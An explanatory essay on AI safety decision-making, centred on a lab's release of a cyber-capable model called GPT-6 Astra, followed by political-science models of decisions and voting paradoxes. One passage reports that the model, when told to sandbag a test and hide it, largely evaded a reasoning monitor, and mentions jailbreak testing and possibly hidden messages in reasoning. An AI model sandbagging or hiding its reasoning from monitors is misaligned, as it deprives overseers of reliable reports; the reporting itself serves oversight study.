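# How AI safety decisions are made inside governments and AI labs

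## What is an AI safety decision, and who takes part in it?

An AI safety decision is a choice about how much danger from an AI system to accept, and on what conditions. Most of these choices concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable built so far. The companies that develop them, called AI labs here, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab decides whether to train a model, whether its own staff may use it and whether to sell it. Governments decide what to require of the labs, and a few run institutes that do pre-release review, which means testing models before the public can use them.

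AI safety decisions concern dangers that are severe and mostly without precedent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People have to judge how likely such harms are without data on past frequencies, and an engineer who ran the tests may well judge differently from an executive who has a launch date to meet.

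### One release, from test results to launch

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that its staff had found could break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules for such models are in its safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

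Testers were the first people to work with the model. They ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and it got a perfect score. They had some doubts about the score. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published at launch, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. So the staff built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests by specialists, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

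According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

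Under the framework, results like these go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests. It then reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. The group recommends release, more testing or different conditions, and the chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

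Outside organisations also took part. The security firm Irregular tested Astra's cyber abilities, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its biological abilities. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, studied how easily people could monitor the model's reasoning. After launch, more organisations became involved in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access to Astra's cyber abilities would include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

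None of these tests alone settled whether to release Astra. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to underperform on a test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that seriously tried to do this. It still released Astra, reasoning that the model broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor and that monitoring would add further protection. Reasonable people could have decided against release based on the same findings. The framework gives the chief executive the job of accepting the remaining risk.

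*Path to Astra* does not show who argued for what in August. The company wrote "we" throughout and named no person or committee behind the finding.

### The recurring bodies

The same organisations turn up in most of the cases that follow.

- Safety teams inside a lab build the tests, design the safeguards and write the reports that executives read.
- Executives control money, staff and launch dates, and the chief executive usually has the last word on a release.
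- A lab's board of directors oversees the chief executive.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the US president on science and technology. Michael Kratsios directs it.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and went by the name CAISI from 2025 until 2026.
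- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service, and it also protects the government's classified networks.
- UK AISI tests frontier models for the British government.
- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

CAISSI links the labs and the US government, so its resources matter. In May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far. Labs often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can see the models' underlying capabilities. Specialists from other agencies take part through an interagency taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,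 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the White House and the Commerce Department were rearranging who controlled it.

### Seven kinds of decision

Much of the risk from a model depends on decisions made before and around its release, though release gets the headlines. Some of these decisions are about training, such as whether to start, pause or resume a run. OpenAI did all three with Astra and its successors in the summer of 2026. Labs also make decisions about internal use, because a capable model can do damage before any customer sees it. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding assistant, the model had to pass what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as a blocking alignment evaluation, a test of whether it respects its limits.

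A decision about safeguards is a judgment of how much protection is enough. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on the other layers of defence and on what an attacker could do with the requests that get through. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another lab releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections. OpenAI must announce any such change, the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other lab's.

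How strict a capability threshold is depends on the people who choose it, even though it looks like a measurement. For three new biology tests in the Astra system card, OpenAI set provisional pass marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admitted that setting them was difficult.

Government rules range from statutes to voluntary agreements, and labs often have to follow several at once. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. The remaining kind of decision is which outside testers get access to a model, which version they get, and for how long.

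The table gives the formal position. The entries for labs follow OpenAI's 2025 framework, and the entry for government rules describes the US federal government.

| Decision | Who formally decides | Who advises | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Board |
| Internal use | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Board; staff on call can stop a single job |
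| Release | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group, outside testers | Board |
| Safeguards | Chief executive or delegate | Safety Advisory Group, outside experts | Board |
| Capability thresholds | Chief executive or delegate for changes to the policy; Safety Advisory Group for whether a model has crossed one | Testing teams, outside experts | Board |
| Government rules | Congress for statutes, president for executive orders | OSTP, ONCD, CAISSI, other agencies | Courts; for a bill, also the president |
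| Access for outside testers | The lab | Safety Advisory Group | The lab or the tester, by declining |

No government body can block any of the lab decisions in this table. The big American labs take part in federal testing voluntarily, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the testing centre still lacked permanent legal standing. Governments can pressure labs in other ways. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later criticised the move.

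### Advising, deciding, vetoing and setting the agenda

Accounts of these decisions often credit a body with more power than it has, usually because they run four different powers together.

An adviser gives a view that the decision-maker may ignore. The Safety Advisory Group has a prominent place in OpenAI's framework, but under that framework the company's leadership can decide without the group, and the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. UK AISI and CAISI are also advisers when they test a model, though a lab that ignores a government tester may face consequences later.

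To decide is to make the choice that takes effect. At OpenAI this power belongs to the chief executive or a delegate.

Political scientists call a person or body a veto player if a policy cannot change without their agreement. It is doubtful whether OpenAI's board meets this definition. Under the 2025 framework, a release does not need the board's prior approval, but the board "may reverse" a decision. A few months earlier, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI said the board's safety committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. Either way, the board has to act to stop a launch. If its members are badly informed, divided or slow, the launch goes ahead, whereas the same weaknesses would delay the launch if the board's consent were required.

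Agenda control, the power to decide which options people consider, in what order and when, is the easiest of the four to miss. The Safety Advisory Group has some of this power because it decides, in unclear cases, whether a model falls under the framework. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which puts a proposal to scrap a launch at a disadvantage from the start. Timetables also affect what people can consider. UK AISI had limited time with Astra and did not finish testing it as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. It therefore made no claim about how well people could monitor Astra overall, so OpenAI's executives had no such finding from UK AISI to consider at launch.

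In government, whoever hears the news first often controls the agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the labs' main point of contact in Washington, so an official there may learn of a dangerous model before anyone in the White House.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from published policies, sworn or official records, the labs' own reports, and the press. These sources vary in reliability.

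A published policy is good evidence of the procedure a lab intended, but weaker evidence of what happened, and weaker still of what will happen next time, because the lab can rewrite it. In February 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or below for risk once safeguards were in place. By April it had dropped that scale and asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the new structure more sensible, but objected that the policy said little about how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment". Changes to the policy go through the same approval process as releases, so the chief executive has the final say, subject to the board, on both releases and the rules for them.

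In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Sworn testimony and official reports reveal more about what happens in practice. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and investigators can demand documents that a company would rather keep private. But these records cover only what someone thought to ask about, usually long after the event, and they may not continue. CAISSI, for example, stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

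A lab's safety reports are first-hand accounts from an interested party. The admissions in them deserve the most weight. OpenAI, for example, had no commercial reason to tell customers that Astra might hide its reasoning from monitors. The reassurances need more checking. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts the Critical cyber finding but calls other claims unjustified, including the claim that the model could not conceal messages inside its reasoning. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

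Unnamed officials quoted in the press are often the only source on an ongoing dispute, and they have their own reasons for talking. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a wire story from October 2026 that relays reporting by the news site The Information, cites two such officials. One, at Commerce, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISSI six months before, which would make the arrangement Lutnick's own idea. The other, at the White House, said the centre's leaders were being moved closer to the White House because of coordination problems with Commerce. Both accounts could be true, but each makes the speaker's side look good. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November relied on two former officials, also unnamed, who said that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories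 describe control moving towards the White House, which is fairly safe to believe, but the motives the officials gave are much less certain.

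## What does it mean to explain a decision as the choice of one rational actor?

People often say that OpenAI decided to release Astra, or that the White House wants control of model testing, as if a company or a government had one mind. Such explanations use the single-actor model, which treats an organisation as one agent with consistent goals that picks the best available option. Political scientists worked out the model's assumptions and possible alternatives to it mostly by studying foreign policy. Their standard example is the Cuban missile crisis.

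On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy called together about fifteen advisers, a group known as the ExCom, who argued for most of a week about how to respond. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of military shipments to the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed six days later. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) explained the choice of a blockade in three ways. Most later work on the subject starts from this article and Graham Allison's 1971 book based on it, *Essence of Decision*.

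### Choosing by expected utility

In the single-actor model, the actor has one set of goals, a list of options, and beliefs about what each option would lead to. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the actor wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with more weight on the outcomes that the actor thinks more likely:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

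Here a is an option, such as a blockade, and o is a possible outcome. The term p(o | a) is the probability the actor assigns to outcome o if it takes option a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. The sign Σ means that the actor adds up the products of these two numbers for every outcome.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the US government values getting the missiles out without a war at 100, leaving them in place at 0, and a war at −1,000. It thinks a blockade has a 60% chance of getting the missiles out, a 37% chance of leaving them there and a 3% chance of starting a war. The blockade's expected utility is then 60 + 0 − 30 = 30. If the government thinks an air strike has an 88% chance of success, a 2% chance of leaving the missiles and a 10% chance of war, the strike's expected utility is 88 + 0 − 100 = −12, and the government should choose the blockade. But if it thinks the strike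 has a 94% chance of success and only a 4% chance of war, the strike's expected utility is 54, and it should choose the strike. The government's choice therefore depends on its estimate of the risk of war, which nobody in Washington could check.

Explaining a government's decision as the choice of one rational actor assumes that the whole government has a single utility function. This is a demanding assumption, because a group that votes may not even rank its options consistently. The actor may still have several goals, since a utility function can weigh them against each other. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, point out that the Soviets could have wanted both to improve the nuclear balance and to protect Cuba from invasion.

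Probabilities are harder to work out when the outcome depends on an opponent who is also calculating. Bendor and Hammond illustrate this with a small game in which the United States inspects Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union installs missiles or holds back. If the Americans inspect closely, the Soviets prefer to hold back. But if the Soviets hold back, the Americans prefer to inspect casually and save the cost of close inspection, and then the Soviets prefer to install missiles. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change on its own), both sides act partly at random. Erratic behaviour by a government is therefore not, by itself, evidence of confusion or infighting.

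Analysts like the single-actor model because they can use it with very little information. Even without minutes of meetings, they can put themselves in the government's position and ask what would make sense. They can also use the model to make predictions, such as that a government is less likely to choose an option once its drawbacks grow. Theories of nuclear deterrence rest on that prediction, since a country has little reason to strike first if it is sure that its enemy could hit back.

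In Allison's single-actor account of the blockade, the US government considers six options. Doing nothing would have let the Soviets greatly strengthen their position and made American promises look empty. Diplomacy would have given them time to finish the sites. A secret approach to the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, was pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles. An invasion would have set American soldiers against 20,000 Soviets, and an air strike might have missed some missiles while killing Soviet troops without warning. The blockade was firm without being violent, left the next move to Khrushchev, and took advantage of American naval strength in the Caribbean.

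This story is coherent, but almost too easy to write. Allison remarks that an imaginative analyst can always find some rationale for what a government did. If Kennedy had bombed the sites, an analyst could have explained that just as well with the second set of invented numbers above. Dividing the government into hawks and doves doesn't help much if the analyst then explains the decision by the goals of whichever faction won, because that still treats the decision as the choice of a single actor, the winning faction.

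### Routines and bargains

Allison's two alternatives explain decisions by what happens inside the government. In the organisational-process model, a decision is the output of standing routines and divided responsibilities, while in the bargaining model it results from contests and deals among officials with different aims and powers.

| | Single-actor | Organisational-process | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
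| Unit of analysis | A choice by the government | An output of one or more organisations | An outcome of contests among officials |
| Mechanism | The actor weighs its options and takes the best | Organisations run existing procedures; leaders choose among them | Officials persuade, trade and form coalitions, using the power their positions give them |
| Evidence | The government's goals, its options and their likely costs | Manuals, contingency plans, budgets, reporting times | Who wanted what, who had access, who allied with whom |
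| Prediction | Behaviour changes when costs and benefits change | Behaviour tomorrow will be close to behaviour today | Behaviour changes when people or their relative power change |

In the organisational-process model, leaders oversee semi-independent organisations that each handle one part of a problem. An organisation prepares for standard situations by rehearsing programs, such as a plan for an amphibious landing. Leaders can choose which program to run and adjust its details, but they can rarely get a new one in a week. They also depend on the same organisations for information.

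Allison uses this model to explain why Kennedy learned of the missiles when he did. On 19 September the intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviets would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Shipping analysts had already noticed that two Soviet lumber ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water, which suggested a bulky, light cargo. A CIA agent had seen the back of a strategic missile a week before, but agents' reports took 9 to 12 days to reach Washington. When officials ordered a flight over western Cuba on 4 October, the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilot would fly it, and the flight did not take place for another ten days. Kennedy later said that with less time to decide he would probably have chosen less prudently.

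The model also helps explain why he did not bomb the sites. Most of the ExCom at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners adapted an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba into one that also covered airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. Military manuals listed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that extensive bombing was necessary, but moving a missile took six days. The general in charge would not promise more than 90% effectiveness, and the limited strike was dropped as an option. It was reconsidered in the second week, after officials looked again at what "mobile" meant.

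Another of Allison's examples has held up less well. Kennedy reportedly ordered the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison inferred from the position of one interception that the Navy had stayed on its original line, about 500 miles out. Joseph Bouchard's *Command in Crisis* (1991), a study of naval operations in several crises, disputes that the Navy disobeyed.

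The model does better on some failures of American intelligence. In the 1950s, analysts predicted a large Soviet bomber force, and then a rapid build-up of intercontinental missiles, based on what they thought the Soviet Union needed. Neither appeared when expected. The Soviet Air Force was a weak service, and until 1960 the Ground Forces, which cared mainly about war in Europe, controlled the missiles. Allison had the benefit of hindsight, but an analyst could have looked up both facts beforehand.

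In the bargaining model, a decision depends on who takes part and what power each has over the others. Regular channels determine who gets a say on an issue and when. An official's power depends on their formal authority, expertise and outside supporters, how skillfully they use these, and how powerful other officials believe they are. When people push for different outcomes, the result may be one that none of them intended.

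Before the crisis, Republicans had made Cuba a leading issue in the November elections, and in September President Kennedy had promised publicly to act if offensive missiles appeared there. Ignoring the missiles might have made strategic sense, but it would have been very hard for him politically. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, first argued that "a missile is a missile" wherever it stood. Once he saw that the president wanted a strong response, he took up the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, also favoured the blockade. The military chiefs and the CIA director wanted an air strike, and their support for it gave the president a reason to hesitate. In Allison's account, the blockade won because the three men Kennedy trusted most supported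 it, with help from the Air Force's mistaken estimate.

### What officials want

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon in the 1960s, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that officials in the same government disagree because most of them sincerely want what is good for the country but judge it by their own organisation's needs. An earlier article he wrote with Allison, quoted in E-International Relations' *Allison’s Slow “Waltz” with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, tied an organisation's health to its influence, its missions and the capabilities it needs to carry them out. Air force officers who favour bombers, for example, will honestly believe that the country needs more of them.

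Halperin's best-known case is the 1967 decision on missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and their allies in Congress wanted a large system against Soviet missiles, and McNamara wanted none. President Lyndon Johnson approved a small one, which officials justified by the threat from China. McNamara announced it in a speech in which he mostly explained why a large system would be useless. The policy and the speech are hard to explain by the goals of a single actor.

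Officials describe this pattern with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", also called Miles's law after Rufus Miles, a manager at the US Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s. One of his examiners, a persistent critic of an agency, took a job there and soon began defending it, as Miles had predicted. If the saying is right, an analyst can forecast an official's position from their job alone, which would make the bargaining model much easier to use.

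*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, moves further from the idea of a deliberate choice. It describes organisations, such as universities, whose goals are unclear and whose members come and go. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for a decision arise more or less independently, and the outcome depends on which of them coincide. Often someone starts with a solution and keeps it until a suitable problem appears. In a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, organisations often made choices without resolving any problem, either because no problem was attached to the choice yet or because the problems had moved elsewhere.

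The model fits part of what happened in October 1962. The Joint Chiefs already had plans for attacking Cuba, and the missiles gave them an occasion to propose using those plans. But it describes the ExCom poorly overall, because a small group gave one problem its full attention under a leader who could end the discussion. The model should work better for decisions that busy people make between other meetings.

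### Objections and replies

Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) argues that the bargaining model excuses presidents too easily. A president chooses most of the important players and sets the rules. If he cares about an issue, he can make the bureaucracy give him alternatives, and officials know they risk his anger if they defy him. Krasner concludes that the president remains responsible for what his government does, and that a theory that blames the bureaucracy instead leaves voters with nobody to hold to account.

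One reply is that a president does not necessarily control the people he appoints. Officials can have allies in Congress who will make trouble for him, and they often know things that he does not. Bendor and Hammond accept both points but think they have limits. If his advisers disagree, the president can pick a side, and if he takes an interest he can learn enough to test what they tell him. They cite Kohl's 1975 comparison of several models, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view on it. This finding seems the most useful part of the exchange, because an analyst can use it to predict where bargaining will occur. Responsibility is a separate question, since Kennedy could be fully answerable for the blockade even though a label in a military manual had narrowed his options.

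Bendor and Hammond's main complaint is that Allison built his models loosely. They sort models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether goals conflict, whether people are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. The organisational-process model and the bargaining model can both fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational people who want different things. Allison's hypotheses also do not follow strictly from his assumptions, so confirming one of them does little to support the model behind it. The bargaining model includes so many factors, down to officials' personalities, that almost any decision would fit it. Allison had partly answered this criticism by describing his three accounts of the blockade as ways of generating hypotheses that others would still have to test.

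Following a routine can also be a rational choice. Thinking takes time, and a rule that works well on average may work better than analysing every case afresh, as Allison acknowledged. Without rehearsed procedures, the Navy could not have mounted a blockade within days. Simple rules can also produce complex behaviour, as they do in chess. Bargaining is compatible with rationality too, since each official may calculate carefully and the group may still end up with a result that nobody wanted. Evidence of routines or bargaining therefore counts against the idea of a single actor with unlimited time to think, but it does not show that the people involved were irrational.

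The ExCom may not have bargained at all. Bendor and Hammond find almost no vote-trading, splitting of differences or leaking to the press in its deliberations. Its members may well have shared the same goals and disagreed about how to achieve them, and people in that situation usually try to persuade each other before they trade. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, argued for an air strike and came away in no doubt that the president would decide. These are good reasons to doubt that the members bargained, but they weaken the broader claim that the participants mattered less, because Kennedy began the week leaning towards an air strike and changed his mind after hearing particular people argue against it. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have blown up.

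Miles's law has held up less well. McNamara ran the Defense Department but was among the least warlike people in the room, while many of the officers under him wanted to attack. David Welch, reviewing Allison's models in 1992, argued that officials' jobs were a poor guide to the positions they took. Allison had claimed high reliability only for certain issues, such as budgets and weapons purchases, and had allowed for the beliefs that people bring to a job. But Edward Rhodes tested the idea on one such issue in 1994 and found that the branch the US Navy's chief came from did not predict whether the Navy spent more on aircraft carriers, submarines or surface ships. A weaker claim still holds, that a job affects which problems a person notices and has to answer for.

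### What the tapes changed

Allison relied on the public record and on interviews with participants. Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published extensive transcripts in 1997. Allison and Zelikow used this material to revise the history in the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999).

The recordings confirm that Kennedy leaned towards an air strike on the first day. They also show him on 27 October arguing, against most of his advisers, for taking seriously Khrushchev's offer to exchange the missiles in Cuba for American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. That evening, without the knowledge of most of the ExCom, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed if the Soviets kept the deal secret. Allison's 1969 single-actor account treated this exchange as an option the government considered and rejected. Some participants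 who could have corrected him were still keeping the secret. Sorensen admitted in 1989 that he had edited the deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

This supports Krasner's argument, since the president bypassed the committee on the most sensitive point and decided with a few people. It also suggests that interviews are weak evidence of who wanted what.

Soviet sources have since shown that Cuba held about 42,000 Soviet troops, roughly twice the number in Allison's account, and that they had short-range nuclear weapons the ExCom did not know were there. An invasion was therefore far more dangerous than its supporters believed. A single-actor explanation can accommodate this, because it depends on what the actor believed at the time, but the ExCom was working with badly mistaken probabilities.

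### Telling the explanations apart

A single decision often fits all three models. One way to distinguish them is to look at what happens when a policy's advantages and drawbacks change but the organisations and people stay the same. A single rational actor should adjust soon after learning of the change. Organisations should carry on much as before until a leader intervenes or an obvious failure discredits the routine. If policy results from bargaining, it should change when somebody gains or loses power, possibly without any change in its advantages and drawbacks. In 1968 Allison applied this reasoning to the Vietnam War and predicted that North Vietnam would surrender when Hanoi changed its leaders or the balance of power among them, rather than when its leaders changed their minds. The war did not test this prediction because North Vietnam never surrendered.

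Evidence for the organisational-process model has to include dates. The analyst would want to know whether the options considered matched plans that already existed, who produced the estimates, and whether that body would also have done the work. The dropping of the air strike is weak evidence for the model, because a single actor with the same false belief would also have dropped it. The stronger evidence is that the false belief came from an old plan and a manual, and that the option returned when officials reread the manual, although the missiles had not changed.

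To apply the bargaining model, the analyst needs to know what each person wanted before the argument began and what they settled for. A concession on one matter in return for support on another would be strong evidence of bargaining, and so would a final policy that nobody had proposed. Bargaining differs from persuasion, in which people change their minds because they learn something, and from command, in which they fall silent once the leader has spoken. It is hard to tell these apart from memoirs, because their writers know how things turned out, whereas Kennedy's tapes recorded his advisers while the outcome was still open.

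## Why can a group of rational people fail to choose consistently?

A single rational actor can rank its options from best to worst, and the ranking does not depend on the order in which it considers them. A group may have no such ranking, even if every member has one and reports it honestly. The problem comes from combining the members' views into one, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely when it arises.

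### Three factions and three options

A hypothetical lab's release committee consists of three equal factions. They must decide what to do with a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The committee can hold the model back, release it in stages starting with selected customers, or release it to everyone at once. (The committees, officials and figures in the worked examples below are also invented.)

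Faction A worries about misuse, so it wants as few users as possible. Faction B thinks the company has to release something soon but would rather start small. Faction C thinks the model will help defenders more than attackers if everyone gets it at the same time. It expects a staged release to leak to criminals while most defenders are still waiting for access, so it would rather hold the model back than stage the release.

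| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hold | Staged | Full |
| B | Staged | Full | Hold |
| C | Full | Hold | Staged |

The committee votes on two options at a time. A and C prefer Hold to Staged, A and B prefer Staged to Full, and B and C prefer Full to Hold. Every option loses to another by two to one, so the committee has no best option. This is called a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

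The order of voting now decides the result. If the committee starts with Hold against Staged, Hold wins and then loses to Full. If it starts with Staged against Full, Staged wins and then loses to Hold. If it starts with Full against Hold, Full wins and then loses to Staged. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who sets the order can get any of the three results. For example, a chair who wants a full release could make the cautious-sounding suggestion that the committee first choose between holding the model and staging its release.

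Members who see this coming can vote tactically. Hold would lose to Full, A's last choice, so A should vote for Staged in the first round, and Staged would then beat Full. The chair can plan for this by starting with Staged against Full. B will then vote for Full, because Staged would lose to Hold in the second round. The chair still gets a full release, but has to know how far ahead the members are thinking.

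Cycles require a particular pattern of disagreement. If each of the three factions picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a cycle would occur about 6% of the time (in 12 of 216 combinations). Colleagues' rankings are usually more alike than random ones, so cycles are probably rarer among them.

In 1948, the British economist Duncan Black identified one important way in which voters' preferences can be alike. Suppose C stops worrying about leaks and cares only about how many people get the model, so it ranks Full first, Staged second and Hold last. All three factions now place the options on one scale, from Hold through Staged to Full, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Staged beats Hold with the votes of B and C, and beats Full with the votes of A and B. Black proved that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when an odd number of voters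 have preferences like these. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, here B, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

With three options, the preferences fit on a single scale if there is an option that nobody ranks last, because that option can go in the middle. In the original committee, every option was somebody's last choice.

C's worry about leaks had added a second question, about how much of a head start attackers would get. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) points out that Black's result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one respect. It gives conditions under which one option cannot be defeated if a challenger needs 64% of the votes. That rule would not help this committee, because two of its three factions together hold 67%. Release decisions often combine questions about who gets a model, when, and with what safeguards,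 so a committee cannot count on its members judging the options on one scale.

### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can solve the problem completely. He looked for a procedure that would turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, the procedure has to meet five conditions:

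- It works for any rankings the members might have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

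If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except the one that forbids cycles.

The condition about pairs is the most controversial. A Borda count, which gives points for each place in a member's ranking, violates it. Suppose each faction gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. In the original committee, all three options tie on three points. If C then moves Staged from last place to second, Full still has three points but Hold drops to two. Full is now ahead of Hold, although no faction has changed its mind about those two. A faction can also gain by lying. If Staged were really C's second choice and C voted honestly, Staged would win with four points, but C could force a three-way tie by ranking Staged last.

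Arrow's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, but a particular committee may never have one of the sets that cause problems. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, therefore go too far when they conclude that the "will of the people" is an illusion. The theorem also assumes that members report only the order of their preferences, because Arrow thought that nobody could meaningfully compare the strength of one person's wishes with another's. A committee that scores its options drops that assumption, but it then has to rely on its members meaning the same thing by a score of seven.

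### Agreeing on the reasons but not on the result

Committees' judgments of fact can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a lab's rule is to release a model if and only if the tests were adequate and the safeguards work. Three committee members have read the same reports.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Do the safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
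| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most members think the tests were adequate and most think the safeguards work, yet most oppose the release that follows from those two findings, even though each member's own answers are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars noticed it first, in courts where several judges must decide both whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a more extreme example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they can bear the loss, yet all three oppose the sacrifice because each rejects a different one of those claims.

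If the release committee voted on the premises and accepted whatever followed from them, it would release the model and could give clear reasons, but two of its three members would think the decision was wrong. If it voted directly on release, it would hold the model back but have trouble explaining why to the engineers, because one majority thinks the tests were adequate and a different majority thinks the safeguards work.

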